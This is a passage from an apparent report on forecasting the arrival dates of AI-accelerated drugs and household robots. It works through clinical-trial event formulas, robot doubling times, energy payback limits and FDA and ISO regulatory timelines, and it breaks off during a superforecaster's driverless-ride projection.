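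Engineers have sometimes done this kind of analysis long before anyone could build the technology. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could drive a rocket fast enough to escape Earth's gravity and that gunpowder could not. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples. Tsiolkovsky also showed only that such a rocket was possible, which is easier than predicting when someone will build one.

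A detailed design can set an upper bound on the earliest feasible date, and a physical limit can set a lower bound. If engineers can describe a workable path that takes eight years, the earliest feasible date is at most eight years away. If the technology needs a step that nobody can finish in less than five years, that date is at least five years away. Forecasters often have only one of these bounds and can easily mistake it for the date itself.

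### Adding up the steps

To find the earliest date for a robot or a medicine, a forecaster lists the steps between today and the milestone and marks which ones have to wait for others. A company cannot test a drug in patients before it has a drug, but it can build the plant that will make the drug while the trials are still running. Only the longest chain of steps that must follow one another affects the date. The forecaster divides the usual length of each step in that chain by the speed-up that AI could provide:

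time = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + t₃/s₃ + …

Here t is how long a step takes today, and s is how many times faster AI could make it. If AI can't speed up a step, s is 1.

Suppose a drug takes ten years to reach patients, and discovery accounts for three of them. If AI makes discovery ten times faster and changes nothing else, the drug takes 3/10 + 7, or 7.3 years. Even instant discovery would leave seven years. If discovery were ten times faster, getting the total down to one year would still require cutting the other seven years to about eight months.

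If half of a single drug's development speeds up tenfold and the other half stays at its current speed, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times faster, because one half has to wait for the other. Biology as a whole would speed up 5.5-fold, because the half of progress that speeds up tenfold doesn't have to wait for the rest. Laboratories could therefore make discoveries far faster than today for several years before patients noticed much difference.

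Failures can lengthen the path to a working drug. Teslo puts the success rate for drugs entering clinical trials at about 10%. A company that tested ten unrelated candidates at once would have about a 65% chance that at least one works. But if researchers have to learn why the first drug failed before they can design a better one, they have to make the attempts one after another, and two full passes through the 7.3-year path take 14.6 years.

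### From doubling times to dates

For robots, the longest chain of steps depends heavily on the milestone. The first robot that can fold a basket of family laundry needs good software and one working body. Making a billion robots, about one for every eight people, requires an enormous number of factories, and building the factories takes most of the time.

If robots help to build more robots, the time to reach a given number is

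years = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting number)

The dates below assume, for illustration, that growth begins in 2030 with 100,000 capable robots. Reaching a billion requires a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13.3 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 10,000).

| Doubling time | Years to reach 1 billion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | 80 | 2110 |
| Two years | 27 | 2057 |
| One year | 13 | 2043 |
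| One year at first, halving after every five doublings | 8 | 2038 |
| One year at first, halving after every three doublings | 6 | 2036 |
| One year at first, halving after every doubling | 2 | 2032 |

The six-year row is based on the pace of the world's most recent doubling, and the one-year row uses Forethought's estimate for the fast scenario. In the last three rows, growth speeds up as robots get cheaper. Forethought's figures show that output across the whole economy has to double about three times before costs halve, with a range of about one to ten doublings for individual industries.

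Starting with a million robots instead of 100,000 saves only 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years if each doubling takes a year. The starting number would matter even less if ordinary factories, with human workers, built the first robots. If the world had 20 million robots after four years, roughly as Binder expects, it would need only 5.6 more doublings. At one year each, the total would be just under ten years instead of 13.

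The last two rows can't be taken literally. If the doubling time halved after every doubling, the final doublings would take an hour or two each. Even if it halved after every three doublings, robots would be doubling every 23 days by the end. Eventually the machines, materials or energy needed to build robots would stop the doubling time from shrinking. If the doubling time never fell below six months, the six-year path would take about eight years.

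### Energy payback time

Energy sets one such limit. The energy payback time of a power source is how long it has to run to produce the energy that went into building it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and generates 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. If all its output goes into making more panels, the number of panels cannot grow faster than

maximum growth rate = 1 ÷ energy payback time

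With continuous growth, the doubling time is at least 0.69 times the energy payback time, so panels with a ten-day payback time could double in number in about seven days at best. An economy that runs entirely on them cannot keep growing faster than that, even if everything else it needs takes no energy to make.

Today's solar industry is much slower. Using the US government's industry tables, Binder calculates that solar electricity in an automated economy without fossil fuels would have a payback time of about 1.6 years, counting all indirect inputs. Energy alone would then prevent the economy from doubling in less than about 13 months.

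Binder then asked how short the energy payback time could become. His solar panel is a thin plastic film that machines would roll out across the ground and pin down with steel staples. It would last one year instead of the usual 25, because most of the material in an ordinary panel is there to help it survive decades outdoors, which would be unnecessary in an economy that doubles every few months. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. If industry could make every material with the least energy that thermodynamics allows, this would take about three days. Epoch AI names Binder's work as the only public example it could think of that follows its three steps.

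The smelters, factories and trucks that build the system also take energy to make. In an economy that grows quickly, most machines are young, and each has had little time to spread its own energy cost over the things it produces. For the version with batteries and a long power line, Binder's figures lead to

1/g = 10.4 + 154g

where g is the growth rate per day. The 10.4 days are the payback time of the power system itself, and the 154g is the extra burden of the machinery, which rises with the growth rate. The solution is growth of about 5.4% a day, or a doubling every 13 days. The time it takes to process materials and build the factories raises that to 16 days.

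This limit covers only energy, and it assumes a type of solar cell that manufacturers have not yet mass-produced. It also assumes a battery catalyst that would have to last a year, but researchers have demonstrated it for only hundreds of hours. At around 100 terawatts, a few doublings of the world's present power use, the panels would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium, although seawater could supply more iodine and other designs might not need caesium.

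In Binder's calculation, which assumes existing production methods with robots in place of workers, free energy shortens the economy's doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. Steel and machine tools then become the main constraint. Binder thinks robots and computer chips could be even more limiting, because they have long supply chains that are hard to analyse from basic physics. Energy limits alone would allow a doubling time of weeks, but there is no comparable calculation for the robots themselves.

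### Time to build the factories

The money and materials put into a factory produce nothing until it is finished. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years, according to the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Since builders spend the money gradually, the average dollar produces nothing for about half the construction time.

In that analysis, an automated economy whose factories run around the clock doubles in about 10.5 months if new factories and equipment come into use at once. The doubling time rises to 12.6 months if a factory takes a year to build and equipment takes about five weeks to arrive, and to 14.1 months if a factory takes two years. Over 13.3 doublings, the increase from 10.5 to 14.1 months delays the billionth robot by about four years.

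Construction time becomes a much greater problem as growth speeds up. If robots were doubling every 23 days and a factory took 168 days to build, as Tesla's did, builders who started work when there were a million robots would open the factory when there were more than 100 million. Robot crews could shorten the job, perhaps to three months, but the stock would still double about four times before the factory opened. A minimum doubling time of several months therefore seems more realistic than one of several weeks, at least until companies find a way to make robots without large, complicated plants.

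The date depends mostly on the first few doublings. On the path where the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three take three years out of a total of less than six, and by then there are only 800,000 robots. Whether robots could eventually double in two weeks or in three hardly affects the date, so studying how quickly companies can build their first few robot factories would improve the estimate more.

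### How long a trial has to run

For a medicine, the slowest step is often the last large trial. Researchers usually divide patients at random into two groups, or arms, and give one the new drug and the other a placebo or an existing treatment. They then count events, such as heart attacks, fractures or deaths, until they have enough to tell the drug's effect from chance.

Trial designers commonly use a formula by the statistician David Schoenfeld, which *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* applies to a trial in heart failure. With equal numbers of patients in the two arms, it is

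d = 4(z₁ + z₂)² ÷ (ln HR)²

- d is the number of events needed, counting both arms together.
- z₁ depends on how strictly the trial guards against a false positive. At the usual two-sided significance level of 5%, a drug with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing to help or harm, and z₁ is 1.96.
- z₂ depends on the trial's power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For 90% power it is 1.28.
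- HR is the hazard ratio, the rate of events among treated patients divided by the rate in the other arm. At a hazard ratio of 0.8, the drug prevents about a fifth of the events.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

To convert events into time, suppose the trial has 10,000 patients and 2% of them have an event each year, averaged over both arms. That gives 200 events a year.

| Hazard ratio | Events needed (about) | Time to collect them |
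|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3,800 | 19 years |
| 0.8 | 844 | 4.2 years |
| 0.7 | 330 | 1.7 years |
| 0.5 | 88 | 0.44 years (about five months) |
| 0.3 | 29 | Under two months |

A trial of a drug that halves the risk needs about a tenth as many events as a trial of one that cuts it by a fifth. The stronger drug prevents more of the events being counted, but this adds little time. If patients in the comparison arm have the same risk in both trials, the stronger drug's trial takes about six months, instead of the five it would take if events occurred as often as in the other trial.

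The assumptions are close to the figures from a real trial. *SELECT* describes a study of the obesity drug semaglutide in 17,604 people with heart disease. They had 1,270 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, and the hazard ratio was 0.80. Average follow-up was 39.8 months, according to *First study with positive cardiovascular outcome in obesity*, so about 2.2% of the patients had an event each year. The total is higher than the 844 events in the table, but the extra events may still have been justified, because organizers have to choose a trial's size before they know how well the drug works.

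The length of a trial also depends on its patients' risk. *Cardiovascular Safety and Benefits of Semaglutide in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Nauck and Quast, 2021) compares trials of several related diabetes drugs. Harmony Outcomes had 9,463 patients, a hazard ratio of 0.78 and a median follow-up of 1.6 years, while REWIND had 9,901 patients, a hazard ratio of 0.88 and a median follow-up of 5.4 years. REWIND's weaker effect is one reason to expect a longer trial. Fewer than a third of its patients also had cardiovascular disease at the start, compared with all of those in Harmony, so events were likely to occur more slowly.

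### Are trials slow because drugs are weak?

The formula supports Amodei's argument that weak drugs make trials slow. He points out that the average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months. His example of the strong drugs that he expects to take about a year is the mRNA vaccines for Covid. Regulators approved them in nine months, and he thinks it should have taken about two. The vaccines worked well, but their trials were also fast because infections were very common during the pandemic. A vaccine against a rare disease could work just as well and still take years to test.

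The formula also leaves out the time needed to recruit patients and the months some drugs take to have any effect. Royston and Parmar (2014), in *An approach to trial design and analysis*, warn that the hazard ratio may change during a trial, although the usual calculation assumes it is constant. In one ovarian cancer trial, the treatment's effect was greatest at the start and had disappeared by about four years. A five-month trial of such a drug would have overstated its benefit.

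Safety can take longer to establish than benefit. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people. If the side effect takes three years to develop, they also have to wait three years, however many people they treat. *Proxy Praxis*, a case study from the think tank Institute for Progress, describes Merck's development of odanacatib, an osteoporosis drug. Merck spent 12 years on the programme and enrolled more than 16,000 women. The drug met its goals for effectiveness, but the company abandoned it after a later analysis found a higher risk of stroke.

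A stronger drug would still save a lot of time. Suppose the seven years after discovery in the earlier example include a final trial of 4.2 years. If the drug is strong enough to cut that trial to 0.44 years, the total time falls from 7.3 years to about 3.5. That saves 3.8 years, compared with 2.7 from making discovery ten times faster.

But 3.5 years is still much longer than one. Amodei's forecast allows for "a few tries" within five to ten years. Three full passes would take three years at one year each, 10.5 years at 3.5 years each, and 22 years at 7.3 years each, so only the one-year passes would fit. In practice, researchers could often learn enough from a small early trial to start again without finishing the whole path. His timeline is therefore possible for some diseases, but only if recruitment, manufacturing, safety checks and approval speed up along with the science.

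### Osteoporosis

Teslo's main objection to Amodei is that a trial's chance of success and its speed are separate. Osteoporosis shows why this matters. The disease weakens bones and causes fractures, mostly in women after menopause, and researchers have an unusually good way to test drugs for it. A rat whose ovaries have been removed loses bone much as a woman does after menopause, and drugs that help the rat usually help people. Teslo reports that 83.7% of final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases.

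These trials are nevertheless among the slowest and most expensive. They typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Even patients at high risk seldom break a bone in any given year, so researchers spend most of that time waiting for fractures. Teslo found only two drugs still in late-stage development, although the disease is common and companies can be fairly confident that a candidate will work.

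Her example is convincing about confidence, but it doesn't quite answer Amodei. A high success rate means that drugs reliably have some effect. The number of events a trial needs depends on how large that effect is, and a trial of a drug that nearly eliminated fractures would need far fewer events. Part of the disagreement may also come from a misattributed remark. Teslo quotes Amodei as telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials would take one year. In the transcript, Patel supposes a year, and Amodei says only that trials will go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". Amodei's essay does give the one-year figure, though, so the objection still applies to something he wrote.

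Better drugs can also make the next trial harder. Once an effective treatment exists, researchers often have to test a new drug against that treatment instead of a placebo. Suppose the existing drug prevents half of all fractures and the new one prevents 60%. A trial against a placebo would have a hazard ratio of 0.4 and need to record about 50 fractures, while a trial against the existing drug would have a ratio of 0.8 (0.4/0.5) and need 844. According to IFP, the Harvard researcher Mary Bouxsein warned in 2008 that this was happening in osteoporosis. If AI produces a series of good drugs for the same disease, the later ones could take longer to test than the first.

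A trial can finish sooner if it measures a surrogate endpoint, an earlier marker that stands in for the outcome of interest. In December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted bone density at the hip, measured after 24 months, as a surrogate for fractures in trials for postmenopausal women. Trials that wait for fractures can take two to five years, according to the FDA (2025). IFP cites estimates that trials using bone density would need 500 to 1,000 patients and less than 18 months, but a trial that uses the 24-month measure can't finish that quickly.

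Surrogates can also mislead. In an earlier trial, fluoride made patients' bones denser without reducing fractures, because it changed the bone's chemistry and made it more brittle. IFP considers this an exceptional case, and current rules would probably stop such a drug before it reached patients. But an AI system that searched millions of molecules for those that raise bone density most might well find other drugs like fluoride.

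A reader replying to Teslo at Asimov Press pointed out that if a new drug for a chronic disease left every patient perfectly healthy within a few months, nobody would need 15 years of studies to see that it worked. This seems right for diseases with obvious symptoms, where a small trial is enough to show that people who could not walk now can. The argument applies less well to osteoporosis, because a patient who has not broken a bone looks the same whether the drug prevented a fracture or she was never going to have one.

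### Why ageing is the hardest case

An anti-ageing drug would have all of these problems. Most people taking it would be healthy, so the illnesses and deaths that a trial counts would be rare, and any benefit would build up slowly over decades. Teslo calls ageing the most extreme case for this reason, and Amodei agrees that researchers would need a faster way to learn from their experiments.

A rough calculation shows how much longer a trial takes when a drug's benefit builds up slowly. The trial has 10,000 healthy middle-aged people, and 0.5% of the comparison arm die in the first year. An adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years. If a drug immediately halved that risk, the trial would take a little over two years to show it. If the drug instead halved the speed of ageing, a treated person would have aged six months less than expected after the first year, and their risk of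 death would be only about 4% lower. The trial would then take about ten years. If the drug slowed ageing by a tenth, the trial would take more than twenty years.

A normal four-year trial would probably miss the effect of a drug, even one that halved the speed of ageing. Testing it in older volunteers would give an answer sooner because more of them die each year. But the drug might work less well in people who have already aged, so a poor result in 80-year-olds would not rule out a benefit for people who start at 50.

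Amodei thinks the most important thing needed may be a reliable biomarker of ageing, a measurement that researchers can take in months and that a drug can't improve without slowing ageing itself. To show that a marker meets this test, researchers need trials that record both the marker and how long people live, and those trials take a long time. The bone-density project took 12 years, even though doctors had used the measurement since the 1980s and other researchers had already run the 50 trials that supplied the data. IFP expects that a newly discovered marker could take several decades under the current system. AI could speed up the analysis and perhaps find a good candidate quickly, but researchers would still have to wait for the volunteers to age.

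Amodei suggests that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years, and that this could double the human lifespan to about 150 years. The oldest people alive in 2026 are under 120, so nobody can turn 150 before about 2056, whatever AI discovers. A treatment that eventually lets someone reach 150 could exist much sooner, perhaps within Amodei's five to ten years, but for a long time doctors would have to judge it by biomarkers and by how slowly its users seemed to age.

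## Regulation as a variable in each scenario

Unlike the rate at which people age, the amount of evidence a drug needs is set by governments, which can sometimes change it within a year. Any forecast of when a drug or robot will arrive therefore includes an assumption about future law, even if the forecaster doesn't state it.

Regulation can delay a product in three ways. Regulators take time to review an application, often a fixed period such as 30 days or ten months. They also require evidence, which may take years to collect. And companies may not know which rules will apply when their product is ready, so they wait, or collect evidence that regulators never ask for.

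A forecaster can estimate the earliest feasible date by adding up the time each step takes. Regulatory review is one of those steps, and AI can shorten it only if the agency agrees. Evidence requirements make a step longer or add a new one. The forecaster has to treat uncertainty about the rules as a probability, because it has no duration of its own. Suppose there is a 70% chance that one large trial will be enough for a drug, and a 30% chance that the company will need a second one, which takes four years. The average delay is 1.2 years (0.3 × 4), but the actual delay will be either zero or four years.

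Forecasters should therefore state the rules they assume in each scenario. Two forecasters who agree about a drug's biology could predict approval dates four years apart because one expects a single trial and the other expects two, and readers would probably mistake this for a disagreement about AI. Stating the rules also lets forecasters check, after a forecast fails, whether the science or the law differed from what they expected.

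### From the first volunteer to approval

To test a new drug in people in the United States, a company files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. The company may begin the trial after 30 days unless the FDA puts it on hold. Phase 1 tests safety and dose, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit, and phase 3 measures the benefit in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then applies for approval.

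| Step | Usual time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the IND | Varies | Laboratory safety tests and manufacturing data |
| Review of the IND | 30 days | Fixed review period |
| Phase 1 | Up to 2 years | Ethics review, hospital contracts, recruitment, treatment |
| Phase 2 | Several months to 2 years | Recruitment and treatment |
| Phase 3 | 1 to 4 years | Recruitment, and waiting for enough events |
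| Final review | 10 to 12 months | The FDA's target period |

The phase 1 figure comes from *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (Mikhail), and the final review period comes from *FDA Offers Speedier Approvals to Drug Companies Aligning With 'National Priorities'* (Brown, 2025). Prasad and Makary, who were both senior FDA officials at the time, write in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) that the average time to bring a drug to market easily exceeds seven years. The two review periods account for only about one of those years, and most of the rest is spent gathering evidence.

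Some of that evidence is unnecessary even under current rules. Mikhail, who heads the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, writes that companies submit too much because they don't know what the agency needs for a first trial and fear a hold. The FDA estimates that a company can save 6 to 12 months by preparing only the manufacturing data that phase 1 requires, so uncertainty about the requirements can add far more time than the 30-day review.

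AI could shorten much of the administrative work in clinical trials. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the company Formation Bio says it can save up to half of a trial's time by speeding up recruitment, regulatory filings and similar work. This does not shorten the period in which patients take the drug. Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* cites a more modest estimate that AI tools could cut the clinical phases by more than 20%. If those phases take six years, the two estimates imply savings of up to three years and a little over one year, respectively.

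### What expedited programmes shorten

Most expedited programmes shorten the final review. Under priority review, the FDA aims to decide about four months sooner than usual. Its national priority voucher, introduced in June 2025, cuts the review to one or two months. By December 2025, the FDA had given vouchers for 18 products and announced its first decision. It later approved a Johnson & Johnson drug combination under the programme for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The combination had cut the risk of death by 54% in a phase 3 trial.

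That trial had to happen before the voucher could save any time. On a seven-year path, even an instant final review would save only about an eighth of the time. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* also quotes a critic who says that the agency's political leaders have made almost all the approval decisions, but according to FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, the decision stays with the centre that normally reviews the product. A voucher is a reasonable assumption for a fast scenario, but a central scenario shouldn't depend on a disputed pilot.

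Accelerated approval can save more time, because it changes the evidence required. Since 1992 the FDA has used it to approve drugs on a surrogate endpoint and confirm the benefit in a later trial, as BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* describes. It helps only where researchers have a surrogate they trust. Prasad and Makary's example of a good surrogate is the blood counts that supported the approval of the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001. Later national cancer data showed a dramatic change in deaths.

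The Covid vaccines are at the short end of the range for testing and review times. The FDA authorized Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine on 11 December 2020, three weeks after the companies applied and less than eight months after the first volunteers received it. The companies overlapped the trial phases, and governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. The FDA also used a lower legal standard, which allows it to authorize a product in a declared emergency if it reasonably believes the product may be effective and the likely benefits outweigh the risks. It granted full approval in August 2021.

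Even then, the agency wanted to follow at least half of the participants for two months after their last dose, and extra staff could not have shortened that wait. The vaccines show that regulatory review can shrink to weeks when a government wants it to. They are a poor guide to an ordinary arthritis drug, which would not qualify for emergency rules.

### Australia's notification scheme

Australia lets companies start clinical testing sooner. Under its Clinical Trial Notification scheme, an ethics committee reviews most early trials, and the company notifies the national regulator but doesn't wait for it to do a scientific review. The regulator can still inspect a trial or stop it. Teslo reports that Australian sites begin dosing patients about twice as fast as American ones, although she bases this on informal interviews with industry leaders.

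The saving may be only months per trial, but it grows if researchers have to learn from several early trials in a row. Mikhail compares phase 1 trials that may take up to two years in the United States with nine months in China. At those rates, three trials in sequence would take six years in the United States and two and a quarter in China. The real difference is probably smaller, because Mikhail, whose article argues for reform, seems to be comparing the slow end of the American range with a typical Chinese trial.

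The FDA is now testing a partial alternative, the Expedited IND Pilot, which pairs companies with research institutions that help prepare the application. The agency reviews each part as it arrives, and the 30-day period starts only when the last part is in. Wicks (2026), in *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, observes that the pilot is mainly about what happens before those 30 days. Companies had until 30 October 2026 to apply, so the pilot's effect on trial times is still unknown.

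### One large trial or two

The most important American reform changes the required number of pivotal trials, the large trials meant to support a drug's approval. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced that the FDA would require one by default, plus confirmatory evidence such as data on how the drug works or results from related drugs. Many cancer drugs had already reached the market this way, so the change matters most for other diseases.

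The case for two trials is statistical. A drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help in a trial at the usual threshold, or 250 in 10,000. The chance of this happening in two separate trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary accept the arithmetic but argue that it would apply if companies tested inert substances. Companies today usually know a good deal about how a drug acts before they start a large trial, so a positive result is less likely to be due to chance alone.

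The reform may save more money than time, because companies can run two trials at the same time. The one remaining trial may also have to be larger. *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance FDA issued in June, says the agency generally expects either strong confirmatory evidence or a highly persuasive trial. It adds that the usual threshold may be too lenient when there is little reason to expect a drug to work.

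By the formula for trial length, a stricter threshold could nearly double the time a trial takes. For a drug that prevents a fifth of the events, an ordinary trial needs 844 events, so two need 1,688. A single trial with the same protection against false positives as those two would need about 1,630, which at 200 events a year would take about eight years instead of four. The FDA has not asked for anything this strict, but the one-trial default saves time only if the agency accepts other evidence in place of some of those events.

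The same draft could slow some drugs down. The FDA says it prefers clinical endpoints, which measure how patients feel, function or survive, and calls surrogates an alternative. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests this may signal a wider change in the agency's approach to accelerated approval. For a disease that progresses slowly, losing a surrogate could add more years to a drug's development than dropping the second trial saves.

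Other changes affect testing before human trials. In May 2026 the FDA proposed simpler safety testing for some cancer drugs, as part of a wider effort to replace animal tests with computer models and human cells grown on chips. In September it issued a rule that replaces the terms "animal" and "preclinical" testing with "nonclinical", although it says the standard of evidence is unchanged. A separate framework covers very rare genetic diseases, where a randomized trial isn't feasible. The agency may accept a plausible biological mechanism as part of the case for treatments of these diseases.

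Much of this could change again before a drug designed in 2026 reaches its final trial. US law has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, so the new default is a policy choice that later officials could change. The June document is not binding, and it revises a 2019 draft that the agency never finalized. Prasad and Makary have both left their posts. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reports that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term. In 2027, Congress is also due to consider renewing the law on drug companies' review fees.

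### Faster discovery and the standard of proof

Some companies will probably argue that drugs designed with AI need less testing. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi propose that regulators match each requirement to the uncertainty it resolves. Chemists can compare a near copy of an existing biological drug with the original so closely that another trial in patients may add little. But a drug meant to treat Alzheimer's through an untested mechanism still needs a trial in patients, even if the model that designed it predicts with high confidence that it will work.

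Speed alone seems a poor argument for requiring less evidence, because a trial's positive results are less reliable when few of the drugs entering it work. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter a final trial, one in ten works, and the trial passes 90% of working drugs and 2.5% of useless ones. Then 90 working drugs and about 23 useless ones would pass, so a fifth of the drugs that passed would be useless. If half of the 1,000 drugs worked, that share would fall below 3%.

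For ordinary drugs, the evidence favours Prasad and Makary. Teslo reports a 57.8% success rate for final-stage trials, which implies that roughly six in ten drugs at that stage work. But for drugs with an untested mechanism, the proportion may be much closer to one in ten. AI would justify fewer trials if it raised the proportion of drugs that work, but so far the evidence that it does is weak. Axios cites a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, which found that AI-discovered drugs failed in phase 2 about as often as others. If AI produced ten times as many candidates at the same success rate, ten times as many useless drugs would pass a single trial.

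### Standards for robots that can fall over

In the United States, no agency has to approve a household robot before it goes on sale, although regulators can seek a recall if it proves dangerous. Most of the detailed safety rules are standards that experts from companies and governments write together, often through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

Factory robots have the most settled rules. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) covers their design but does not apply where the public has access. A factory can train its workers and keep everyone else away from the robot, which isn't possible in a home with young children.

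Cutting the power makes most machines safer, but a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect. The first standard for robots that have to balance, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026. In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at a US automation trade group, says that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish around May 2028, a three-year schedule that she considers fast for a standard.

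Household robots are outside its scope. They come under ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, which will replace a 2014 edition. The revision began in November 2021, according to *Robotics*, a project record from DIN, the German standards body. The final draft was still awaiting approval in June 2026, more than four and a half years later.

These standards are not laws, but Franklin points out that companies have to follow them once customers or regulators ask for certification. In the European Union, they also affect who checks a machine. Under the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but the Northern Irish Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) describes two lists of riskier machines with stricter rules. Machines on one list always need an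 outside assessment. Manufacturers can avoid this for machines on the other list only if they follow an official European standard that covers the necessary safety requirements.

Rules for AI in machines arrive later. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add requirements for AI that performs a safety function, such as a vision system that detects people, in machines already subject to the stricter assessment rules. The original AI law would have applied such requirements a year earlier. The machine-tool industry has asked for another delay, this time to part of the Machinery Regulation itself, in CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026). Forecasters who treat a published legal date as certain will sometimes be wrong by a year or more.

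Chinese rules matter too, because China expects to produce more than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* reports that exporters will need licences for certain legged robots from 29 December. The industry ministry has also proposed a mandatory standard that would stop humanoids from encouraging emotional dependence. The need for an export licence could delay a household robot's arrival in Europe even if the robot met every European rule.

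### Driverless cars

The rules for driverless cars can vary greatly from place to place. In the US, each state decides whether and how they may use its roads. Federal regulators set vehicle safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their own cars meet them. A company that adds driving software to an ordinary car does not need federal approval first. A car without a steering wheel may need an exemption, and under 2025 law a manufacturer could get one for at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

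California required separate permits to test self-driving cars without a driver, to deploy them and to charge passengers. Waymo received its permit for driverless tests in October 2018, but could not charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023. Arizona required much less, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. San Francisco's streets are also harder to drive on, so the law explains only part of the nearly three-year gap.

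Regulators can also withdraw permission. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a Waymo competitor, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. A serious accident with an early household robot could have a similar effect on companies that were not involved.

### One drug and one household robot

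Legal delays accumulate differently for the two products. A drug's legal steps have to wait for the drug, but experts can write a robot standard while engineers are still building the robot:

arrival = the later of (robot ready, standard ready) + assessment time

The table applies this to a new drug for a common chronic disease in the United States and a two-legged household robot in Europe. It counts only legal delay, so it leaves out the three trial phases that the drug needs in every scenario. The date when the robot is technically ready, the end of 2027, is an assumption rather than a forecast. The choice of rules for each scenario is also illustrative. The last column shows where the times come from.

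| Product and scenario | Rules assumed | Delay added | Basis for the times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, fast | Notification before the first trial; one pivotal trial; voucher review of 1–2 months | 1–2 months | Review sourced; zero wait before the first trial illustrative |
| Drug, central | 6 months of unnecessary manufacturing data; 30-day review; one pivotal trial; final review of 10–12 months | 17–19 months | Sourced |
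| Drug, slow | 12 months of unnecessary data; 30-day review; a second pivotal trial of 4 years after the first; final review of 13–15 months | A little over 6 years | Second trial and longer final review illustrative; the rest sourced |
| Robot, fast | The maker assesses its own robot under existing rules | None | Illustrative |
| Robot, central | The maker waits for the balancing standard in May 2028; outside assessment of 6 months | 10–11 months | Publication date sourced; assessment illustrative |
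| Robot, slow | Work on a household balancing standard starts in May 2028 and takes 4.5 years; outside assessment of 12 months | About 6 years | Drafting time based on the service-robot revision; the rest illustrative |

If the robot is not ready until the end of 2032, the standards will already exist in all three scenarios, and the delays shrink to zero, 6 and 12 months. Finding the drug five years later would not shorten its legal delay.

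## The central scenario: trends, past cases and expert panels

The central scenario gives the date when a technology will probably arrive. Most plans depend on this date rather than the earliest feasible one. Forecasters estimate the probable date by extending a trend, looking at comparable past cases or asking experts, and each method has different weaknesses.

### What "central" means

"Central forecast" can mean the median, the most likely single path or a trend date, and these can be years apart. Forecasters usually build the most likely path by assuming that every step takes its normal time. A trend date is the year in which past growth would reach the milestone if it continued.

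In the hypothetical forecast for laundry robots, the most likely period was 2029–2030 and the median was the end of 2032. A planned date can precede the median by just as much. Suppose a company must complete five steps before selling a household robot, and each step has an 80% chance of finishing on schedule. Each step will probably finish on time, but the chance that all five will is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If steps seldom finish early, the median date falls well after the planned one.

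The median is the best anchor for a central scenario because it has an exact meaning. If a forecaster gives many good medians, about half of the milestones should arrive before their median dates. A plan or trend is evidence about the median, but the forecaster still has to judge how likely that plan or trend is to hold.

### Extending a trend

Driverless ride-hailing has a short but fairly clear trend. Level 4 vehicles, on the scale of the engineering society SAE, can drive themselves under set conditions without a person ready to take over. At the end of 2024, these vehicles provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (someone with an unusually accurate record on earlier forecasting questions), explains how he got from that number to a forecast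 for 2030.

Mayland first checked whether SAE was likely to change its definition. He also noticed that the 0.27% covered only Waymo, while later figures would have to include Tesla and other companies that might publish less. He concluded from Waymo's growth and a Goldman Sachs analysis that the share was doubling every year. Three doublings give 2.2% at the end of 2027, and six give 17.3% at the end of 2030.

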